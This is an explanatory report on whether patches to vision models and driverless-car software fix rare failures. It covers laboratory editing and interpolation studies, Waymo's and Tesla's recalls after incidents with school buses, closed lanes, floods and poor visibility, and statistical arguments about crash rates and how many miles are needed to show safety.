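The patch worked well on new pictures of the same type, but generic pictures produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained. The search for failures produced the other 8.7. On the shifted tests, which include drawings and objects at odd angles, the search added only 1.9 points for the six classes. Excluding the effect of generic pictures, the transfer ratio is 1.9/8.7, or about 0.22.

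The model may have improved partly by answering "banana" or "lemon" more readily. To check this, Gao and colleagues included 19 groups on which the patch might have made the model worse. For example, the model had mistaken lemons beside tea for consommé, so they tested whether it still recognised consommé. The model did about as well as before on the 19 groups, which makes indiscriminate guessing unlikely.

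Those 19 groups are a better test of harm than of transfer, because the model was already right on 91% of their pictures. The researchers could have tested transfer better by patching 15 of the 30 failing groups and measuring the other 15. For example, a patch for bananas on worktops might have helped with lemons on worktops if the model was reacting to the worktop in both cases.

### Rewriting one rule

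Engineers can try to change a specific rule inside a model instead of training it on many examples. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues did this with a single picture in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021). They wanted a network to recognise vehicles on snowy roads as well as it did on bare ones.

A layer of a network receives a list of numbers k that describes part of a picture. In the simplest case, it multiplies them by a table of weights W to produce an output Wk. Suppose k* is what the layer receives for a patch of snowy road, and v* is what it produces when the same patch is bare. An edit that makes the layer give v* for the snowy road is

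W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ, with u = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The matrix C records how the layer's inputs usually vary. Since uᵀk* = 1, the new weights map k* to exactly v*. For any other input k, the output changes by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by uᵀk, which measures how much k overlaps with k*. An input with an overlap of 0.8 gets 80% of the change, and one with an overlap of 0 is unaffected. The overlap therefore controls both the transfer and the side effects. The edit affects every input that the layer represents like a snowy road, including any the engineers didn't want to change. Real layers are more complicated, so the researchers find the change by optimisation, but they restrict it to the same form.

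In one experiment, researchers replaced the road in a picture of a police van with the texture of snow and used the picture to edit the network. The network then made fewer mistakes on real photographs of other kinds of vehicle in snow. Ordinary further training on the same picture did not help. To check for side effects, the researchers tested the edited network on the 246 ImageNet test pictures that contain snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three pictures.

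In another experiment, Santurkar and colleagues corrected CLIP's tendency to classify a household object as an iPod when a piece of paper reading "iPod" was stuck to it. They edited the model to treat the word as a blank area, again using one picture, and this removed all the errors in their test. Training the model further instead corrected many of the errors, but afterwards the model was worse at recognising real iPods or associated the word with the object in the training picture.

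An edit like this needs an engineer who knows what causes the failure and can make a pair of pictures that differ only in that respect. Removing a distinction can also be a mistake. If a car's network treats snow as bare road, it may recognise more vehicles, but the planning software still needs information about the slippery road.

### Averaging the old model and the new

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, looked for a way to patch CLIP without losing what it already did well. They first trained it further on a task it was bad at. They then took a weighted average of every parameter before and after that training:

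θ_patched = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after.

The value of α ranges from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which gives the fully retrained version. The researchers tried values in between and chose the one with the best average accuracy on the new task and on tasks that CLIP already did well. Developers can adjust the balance later without retraining.

Patching a model separately for each of nine tasks it did poorly on raised accuracy on those tasks by between 15 and 60 points and lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than one point. The tasks included recognising handwritten digits and estimating the distance to the nearest car, two weaknesses that Radford and colleagues had reported. A single model patched for all nine tasks was only about half a point less accurate than a set of specialised models.

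Adding patches one after another is closer to what a driving company does, and it is harder because each patch can undo part of an earlier one. When the researchers trained a small CLIP model on the nine tasks in turn, its combined accuracy ended 4.6 points below where it started without averaging, and 11 points above with averaging after each task. Some forgetting remained, but there was less of it in larger models. Further training changes their parameters less, which probably preserves more of their earlier abilities.

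These patches sometimes helped with classes they were not made for. Ilharco and colleagues split a set of satellite pictures into two halves with different classes and patched CLIP on one half, which raised accuracy on the other half by 7.3 points. Both halves show the ground from above, so the model may have learned something about satellite pictures in general. A patch made using pictures with computer-generated text on them also raised accuracy on real objects with misleading labels by 41 points.

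### The cost on ordinary scenes

Patches vary greatly in how much they reduce accuracy on other images. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny changes calculated to fool it, reduces it a lot. Rusak and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained this way with an ordinary one. Under one type of attack, the adversarially trained network was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary network. But its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 60.5%, compared with 75.2%, and on distortions other than noise it scored 32.0%, about ten points below the ordinary network.

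The loss of less than one point on ImageNet is small by comparison, but a patch with a loss that small can still cause more failures than it prevents if each type of failure is very rare, as in world B. If overturned lorries appear in one scene out of ten million, a patch for them prevents at most one failure in that many scenes, while a loss of one percentage point on other scenes adds 100,000.

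A test that finds no new mistakes is still weak evidence at this scale. If a patched model made none on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures, its true rate of new mistakes could still plausibly be 3 in 50,000, or 600 in ten million. Simply counting these mistakes exaggerates their harm, because most would be harmless in a car, unlike hitting a lorry. But a developer cannot assume that a patch is worthwhile just because average accuracy looks the same.

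A better check is to run the old and new models on the same recorded driving and examine only the scenes where they disagree, without labelling the rest. If 30 million varied scenes contained no new dangerous mistake, the rate of such mistakes would probably be below one in ten million. This check would not cover scenes missing from the recordings.

### Predicting whether a patch will transfer

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls training on altered pictures a dominant way to make models more robust to distortions. The experiments above suggest that developers should choose those pictures based on the cause of a failure, since the same failure can have different causes. A network may miss an overturned white lorry because it has learned to recognise lorries only when they are upright, or because it mistakes a large white surface for sky.

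Training on overturned lorries should also help with overturned buses if the vehicle's position is the problem, or with a white lorry standing upright across the road if the white surface is. By testing both, engineers could learn about the cause of the failure as well as the patch. If the model improves on new pictures of overturned lorries but on neither of these other cases, it has probably learned little beyond that one scene.

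A broad patch is more likely to cover the real cause. For overturned lorries, it would include different vehicles, colours, backgrounds and kinds of light. It should also include upright vehicles in the same places, so the network does not learn a new shortcut from the surroundings. But adding variety without regard to the cause can be wasteful, as the mixture of noise strengths showed.

A strong pretrained model should make both kinds of transfer easier, because it already represents features that different scenes share and loses less of what it has learned during further training. The patch measurements here all come from models published by 2023, so they may understate what current models can do. They also cover only classifiers that name a single object, so they don't show whether a patch for one row of cones closing a lane would help with a different row.

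## What happened after deployed vehicles were patched

Nobody outside a driving company can test its cars with and without a patch, so most of the public evidence about patches in traffic comes from safety recalls. A company in the United States that finds a safety defect in its driving software has to report a recall to NHTSA, even if a software update can fix every car. The recall report describes the defect, how the company responded and what the patch changes. If failures continue, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the patch was adequate.

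Waymo's reports are the most informative because the company owns its whole fleet and knows which software each car runs. Tesla's cars belong to its customers, and NHTSA has had trouble finding out which of them have a particular update.

### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that was letting pupils off. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to the pupils, and past the bus's extended stop sign. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October in response to a media report of the incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

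Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. These features had not caused problems at school buses until a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed a different part of the software that predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The car had detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it, so the fault was in how it responded afterwards.

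Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. They installed a patch on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The patch gives staying still for a school bus priority over getting out of its way. Waymo linked the defect to 12 citations, the last on 14 November, and to no collisions.

The August release may not explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted six incidents since May. Any that happened before the release must have had another cause.

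The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in November, soon after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the patch. The district said only one citation came after the fix, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

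In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a bus because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, so the patched rule does not seem to have been the problem. NTSB investigators also found that five other vehicles passed the same bus, and Austin's schools reported another Waymo incident two days later.

NHTSA announced a recall query on 9 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the patch, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's plan to find the causes of the later incidents, which may differ from the one Waymo patched.

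Most incidents could have come after the patch even if it worked fairly well, because the later period is much longer. By 5 December 2025, the Austin and Atlanta districts had reported 26 incidents. Suppose 25 of them happened before the patch was complete, over about 13 school weeks, or 1.9 a week. About 36 school weeks passed between the patch and the query. If NHTSA counts all 25 earlier incidents, "most" could mean as few as 26 later ones, or 0.7 a week, a fall of over 60%. But if there were 70 later incidents, the weekly rate did not fall.

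Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. It had received 12 in about seven weeks before the patch was complete. At that rate, it would have received about 35 in the roughly 21 school weeks from April to early November, so receiving none suggests a large improvement. Citations apparently continued until March, which suggests that the November patch was not enough on its own.

However, violations that nobody notices don't lead to citations, and neither did the first known event in Waymo's filing. Austin's schools had also asked Waymo to stop operating near them when pupils arrive and leave. If Waymo agreed, its cars would have met fewer school buses.

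### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended in July, says the company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to help the cars better recognise and respond to closures.

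On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or had failed to recognise the construction zone. The second cause is a failure to interpret the scene. A passenger whose car entered a construction zone in May told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that there were construction signs and lights, and that the car sped up.

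Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. The patch improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote agents do more if a car entered one. It started installing the new software on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

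Public reports mention no new entries for the next three months. Waymo's cars then entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. In response, the company changed its operating limits to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures. Then, on 9 November, three cars drove into a coned-off construction zone, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports. Waymo says none of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury.

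California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures after May. It also cited a car that tried to pass police vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them (Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* calls this a rolling road block). The June patch had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so that improvement may not have applied during the traffic break.

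Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide and filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The closed-lane recall covers cars with the newer sixth-generation system as well as the fifth-generation cars recalled in June. Waymo was still developing a software remedy, and its only fix in the meantime was to keep the cars off freeways.

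Entering new closed lanes is the same type of failure the June patch was meant to remove, and the laboratory patches worked best on that type. The three months without a reported case might mean that the patch helped with some closures, or that the cars met fewer difficult ones in summer.

### An officer's hand signals

The other November recall concerned a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began installing a patch in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

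As in the school-bus failure, the car correctly stopped, then drove on while it still had to wait. The school-bus patch had been in use for nearly six months by the time of this crash, but it only changed what a car does near a school bus. The car at the bus drove on because the software calculated that it was in the way, whereas the car at the junction did so because the software no longer detected the person who had told it to stop.

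A more general rule might have prevented both failures by requiring a car that has stopped because of an instruction to wait for a clear sign that the instruction has ended. But an officer can leave a junction without waving every car on, and a car following this rule strictly would then stay stopped. Waymo would probably have to let the car ask a remote agent, which would bring back the problem of queues and wrong answers.

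### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that it drove into the flooded lane. As with the school buses, the perception system detected the hazard, but the car responded wrongly.

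Waymo changed its operating limits the same day and later recalled 3,791 vehicles. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely. This interim patch made encounters with deep water less likely but did not change what a car does when it detects deep water. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA said that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and had to submit an amended report.

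A month after the interim patch, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributes the suspension to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas. The patch covered only faster roads, so these cars may have entered water on slower streets. Waymo may instead have failed to predict where water would collect, since a street can flood within minutes.

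Stopping service in a whole city avoids this difficulty, but a company can use that patch only occasionally. Cars in a city with frequent storms would need to recognise dangerous water and stop before reaching it.

### Tesla cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. When Tesla began removing radar from the system in 2021, it added software to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating this software in October 2024, after companies' mandatory crash reports revealed four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency then began a more detailed investigation, engineering analysis EA26002, which covers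 about 3.2 million cars.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the warning software the next day. Tesla later concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

Tesla's analysis is closer to the laboratory tests than the recall filings are, because it applies a patch to known failures. But it counts crashes that the update "might have affected", which may include some it would not have prevented. The fatal crash may also be one of the three, and if it prompted the update, only two of the other eight crashes would be evidence of transfer. With only nine crashes, the share of such crashes that the update affects could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 70%, even if the nine were a random sample.

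NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. In the crashes the agency reviewed, any warning came only just before impact. A better warning would not restore the camera's view, and the driver would still have to notice it and brake in time.

NHTSA is also concerned that the warning software fails "both as originally deployed and later updated". It did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and planned to examine six more recent incidents. Tesla had meanwhile announced another change, which it calls direct photon counting, and said publicly in April 2025 that the change eliminated the effect of glare on the cameras.

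In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which cars have this feature and whether it would have improved detection in each crash (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked Tesla to define "regressions", a measure that appears often in the company's internal documents. In software engineering, a regression usually means that something stopped working after a change. If Tesla has compared versions, the results could show whether its patches cause new failures as well as whether they fix old ones.

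In an earlier recall, in December 2023, Tesla updated about two million cars with warnings and checks meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. NHTSA opened a query into that recall as well, in April 2024, because cars with the new software had also crashed. It was also concerned that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily undo it. The patch's success depended on changing how drivers behaved, since it didn't help the cars detect obstacles.

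### Patches with no reported recurrence

Waymo's earlier recalls look more successful. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists six recalls up to June 2026. The first three, in 2024 and May 2025, concerned towed vehicles, utility poles, and chains and gates. The software could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. Waymo has filed no second recall for any of these problems, and they are not among the recent failures that CBS News and Infobae described in November 2026.

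The patches may have worked, but the absence of news about further collisions is weak evidence that they did. Companies have to report many crashes to NHTSA, so a new series of collisions with poles would probably become public, but a gentle bump against a chain in a car park might not. By contrast, passengers and police notice when a robotaxi drives into a construction zone, and many school buses have cameras that record passing cars.

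These three patches could still plausibly have lasted because of the type of obstacle involved. A pole or a gate is a solid object, and lidar can measure its position whatever its colour or purpose. Engineers can also reproduce a collision with one fairly easily and check whether the new software avoids it. A closed lane, however, can look different at every construction site, and the car has to understand a combination of signs, cones and vehicles. The towed vehicle fits this explanation less well, because the car had to predict its movement as well as detect it.

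### How the defects came to light

The table includes the November 2026 recalls, for which there is little or no later record yet.

| Defect | How it came to light | What the patch changed | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, earlier recalls: towed vehicles, poles, chains and gates | Mostly low-speed collisions | Prediction and response to objects | No reported recurrence |
| Waymo, school buses | Company monitoring; a media report prompted NHTSA | Behaviour | Most incidents came after the patch; no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
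| Waymo, floods | One car entered floodwater | Operating limits | More cars entered floodwater within about a month |
| Waymo, freeway construction, spring 2026 | Thirteen entries on public roads | Perception, behaviour and operating limits | Eleven entries into closed lanes from October |
| Waymo, officer's signals | A crash | Behaviour, probably | Completed only in November 2026 |
| Waymo, closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Eleven entries on public roads | Operating limits, with freeways excluded | Software remedy still in development |
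| Tesla, poor visibility | Crash reports and media reports | Detection of impaired cameras, and warnings | Might have affected three of nine crashes |
| Tesla, Autopilot recall of 2023 | NHTSA's crash investigation | Warnings and checks on drivers | Further crashes led to a recall query |

In every case in the table, at least one car failed on a public road before the company issued the patch. The table covers only recalls, so it leaves out faults that engineers found in simulation or on test tracks and fixed before release. It is therefore not evidence that such testing is useless.

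Operating limits are the quickest to change. Waymo restricted driving on flood-prone roads on the day of the San Antonio incident, and on freeways the day after seven cars entered construction lanes. New software for the construction zones took another four weeks, and the patch for hand signals began reaching cars four months after the crash. A restriction can keep people safe while engineers work on the cause, but it doesn't improve how the car handles the scene.

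### Why the counts are hard to compare

Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, and the recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488, or 46% more. With more vehicles on the road, total failures can rise even if the rate per mile does not. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in the city tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per mile fell.

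The freeway record has the same problem. Waymo reported 13 entries into construction zones in the roughly six months between the start of its freeway service and the suspension in May. After the June patch, it reported 11 in about four and a half months. The monthly rate was nearly the same, at 2.2 before and 2.4 after. But Waymo had more cars by autumn and extended its freeway service to Austin in September, so its freeway mileage probably rose and the rate per mile may have fallen. A firm answer on whether the patch helped would require the number of freeway miles or, better still, the number of closures the cars passed.

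The entries were also not independent. Five happened on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. The three in November were at the same construction zone on Route 101, near Burlingame. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so seven entries in one day may reflect only one or two kinds of failure. Much of the difference between two monthly totals can therefore come from how many cars happened to pass a particular closure.

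Closer scrutiny can raise the number of reported failures. The bus in Austin that a Waymo car passed on 12 January had outside cameras, including some that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Once NHTSA had opened an investigation, schools had more reason to check such recordings and report what they found. A district without cameras might report nothing even if Waymo cars were passing its buses too.

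Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks Tesla may have missed some as a result. If Tesla improves its records, the number of known crashes could rise even if its cars are getting safer.

In a July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by driving mode and vehicle model. The agency could use this to calculate crash rates for FSD over time. To judge the warning software, it would also need to know how many of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, because drivers may use FSD less in bad conditions.

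The error rate for school buses is best measured per stopped bus the cars encountered. Waymo told Axios it believed that its patched cars handled these encounters better than people do. People do pass stopped buses, as five other vehicles did on 12 January. But investigators examined that bus because a Waymo car had passed it, so the case can't be used to estimate how often people pass stopped buses in general.

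The way cases are selected can make patches look better or worse than they are. Companies usually issue a recall after a run of failures, and part of any run may be bad luck. Suppose a fault causes an average of two failures a month and a recall follows a month with six. The next month will probably have fewer, even if the patch does nothing. Recall queries make patches look worse, because NHTSA opens them when failures continue. Companies also change their software far more often than they file recalls, and outsiders rarely learn whether the other changes worked. The table therefore can't be used to estimate the overall share of patches that succeed.

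Comparing causes is more informative because it does not depend on mileage. The Austin car that followed a remote agent's wrong answer failed for a different reason from the cars whose software judged that they were blocking a bus. Waymo has said publicly about the autumn freeway entries only that a car may enter a closed lane in unusual circumstances. If the software again gave too much priority to other hazards, the June patch did not fix the fault it was meant to fix. If the cars encountered arrangements of cones or barriers that they had not learned to recognise, the patch may have worked on the spring closures but failed to transfer to these.

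## How often reliability claims rest on hand-picked cases

In its recall filings, Waymo counts the times its cars entered closed lanes but not the closures they handled correctly, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them. Many public claims about reliability have the same gap, and some aren't based on driving in traffic. A company may point to a list of situations its car has handled, a benchmark score or a test on old recordings. How useful such evidence is for judging performance in rare scenes depends largely on how the cases were chosen.

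Nobody appears to have counted how many of driving companies' reliability claims rest on hand-picked cases, so the share is unknown. In medicine, researchers have counted the kinds of tests behind approved AI products, but mainly by whether they used previously collected data, which doesn't show whether the cases were hand-picked.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | How cases get into the test | What it can show about rare scenes | What it misses |
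|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over all use | The cars meet them on the road | How much harm all scenes cause together | How a car does in one scene that seldom occurs |
| Scenario catalogue | Regulators, testers or the company choose them | Whether a car handles the listed scenes | Unlisted scenes, and how often the listed ones occur |
| Benchmark of chosen failures | Researchers keep cases that some model got wrong | Whether another model makes the same errors | How common those errors are in use |
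| Test on stored data | Somebody samples an archive, at random or by choice | Accuracy on scenes the archive holds in large numbers | Scenes that nobody recorded |

A study can use old data without hand-picking cases, as when a hospital tests a model on every chest X-ray it took last March. A study that follows new patients can still hand-pick them by leaving out everyone whose scan is blurred.

### Waymo's crash record

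Waymo has published the most detailed failure rates in driving. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
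|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and official mileage for ordinary streets, excluding freeways. Since crash rates vary within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

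It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two cars counts twice. The US had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so confusing the two measures would considerably distort a comparison.

About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows are not adjusted this way, so they may understate the advantage.

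Nobody hand-picked these crashes, and Waymo publishes the data others need to repeat the analysis. But the company chooses where its cars drive. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where the cars repeatedly entered closed lanes.

### Checks by outsiders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, checked the claim with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. After excluding incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation off or without a real crash, they had 736 usable descriptions. They read each one to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, and answered yes or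 maybe for 159 (22%).

Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the 159 in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives results by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes alone, the rate was 81% lower, close to the 82% that Waymo reports.

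Results from San Francisco show how much the human benchmark can matter. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 35% fewer crashes that people would report to the police. Part of the difference comes from counting different crashes. The benchmarks also cover different driving. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets its cars use most, where people crash more.

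The IIHS analysis is independent, but it relies on mileage from Waymo and crash descriptions written by the companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify such descriptions and compared the results with other fields in the same reports. Of 512 crashes for which the report named a police agency, the model labelled 46% as not worth reporting, with no mention of the police in the description. IIHS may therefore have missed some crashes. But it counted 64 Waymo crashes, and Waymo would have needed about 200 to match the human rate, so IIHS would have had to miss about two thirds of them.

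Jang also compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include other companies. From 2021 to 2024, the share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. This suggests that automated cars detect ordinary traffic ahead well, although the mix of crash types cannot show how often they crash.

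Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics call it unfair to compare cars full of expensive sensors with all human drivers, including distracted ones and those in old cars. They say the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles addresses part of this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all drivers and 90% lower than those for drivers of recent cars. The age of the human drivers' cars therefore explains little of the gap.

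Another possible explanation is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. It cannot explain the whole advantage, because a Waymo car's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with a deployed airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did.

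### How many miles a claim needs

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far automated cars must drive to prove that they are safe. If a car fails with probability F in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of F with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F.

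The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − F) is close to −F when F is small. After n miles without a failure, the failure rate per mile is probably below 3/n.

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths occur, the uncertainty in the estimated rate is roughly 1.96/√x, where x is the number of deaths. Reducing it to 20% takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive.

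*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above. Kalra and Paddock use the bell curve only when they expect more than 30 failures.

The IIHS result is based on 64 crashes, so the same formula gives an uncertainty of 1.96/√64, or about 25%. Waymo's crash rate was therefore plausibly 60% to 76% below the human rate.

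Kalra and Paddock thought that existing fleets could never drive far enough to demonstrate reliability before the cars went on sale. Waymo has since made the distance practical, but only by carrying passengers while it collects the evidence. It drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half.

In September 2025, however, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo may not have been at fault, but its comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Counting one death changes the 3 in 3/n to 4.74 and raises the distance needed to 435 million miles. Waymo does not claim a reduction in deaths alone, because it has not yet driven far enough to detect one.

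The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, whereas Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. Another researcher replied to Koopman's warning about such changes by defending the calculation, because it shows when a claim rests on too little evidence even under the best conditions. The researcher also argued that developers already have some reason for confidence before the cars drive those miles, so the useful question is how much the miles add to it.

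Suppose that, before any driving, engineers are 90% sure that a car will practically never kill anyone, and think there is a 10% chance that it is as deadly as a human driver. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds that it is as deadly as a human driver by e^(−Fn), where F is the human rate of deaths per mile. The engineers' doubt falls from 10% to 5% after about 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. But this shorter distance depends on the initial 90% being justified, and that confidence has to come from other evidence, such as tests on scenarios that people chose.

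After its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) argued that its cars could reduce injuries and deaths, citing crash counts together with reconstructed fatal crashes and collision-avoidance tests. A million miles without a serious injury would show only that the serious-injury rate was below 3 per million miles, while the human rate in Waymo's areas is 0.21. So at that stage, any evidence about serious crashes had to come mostly from chosen cases.

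### What a low average can hide

A car can have a very low crash rate and still fail every time in one rare scene. Suppose Waymo's cars met an overturned lorry once every 100 million miles, and each time hit it and injured someone. They would have hit about three by June 2026. Without those three crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would have been 82.4% instead of the 82.1% Waymo reports, and both figures round to 82%.

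The number of serious crashes might not reveal the problem either. Waymo's figures imply about three in 271 million miles, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Even if all three had involved overturned lorries, the reduction would still be 95%.

The bound also applies to encounters with one scene. If a car encounters the scene m times and never fails, its failure rate there is probably below 3/m, or more exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/m) when m is small. The table is based on an assumed perfect record over Waymo's mileage.

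| One encounter every | Encounters in 271 million miles | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 2,713 | 0.1% |
| 1 million miles | 271 | 1.1% |
| 10 million miles | 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 million miles | 3 | 63% |

A fleet with Waymo's mileage could therefore give good evidence about scenes that occur once per million miles, but hardly any about scenes a hundred times rarer. Outsiders cannot use Waymo's data to assess even the more common of these, because the company publishes crashes and miles but not how often its cars encountered a given scene. It sorts crashes into 11 types, such as collisions at a junction or with a cyclist, but these types don't distinguish unusual scenes from ordinary ones.

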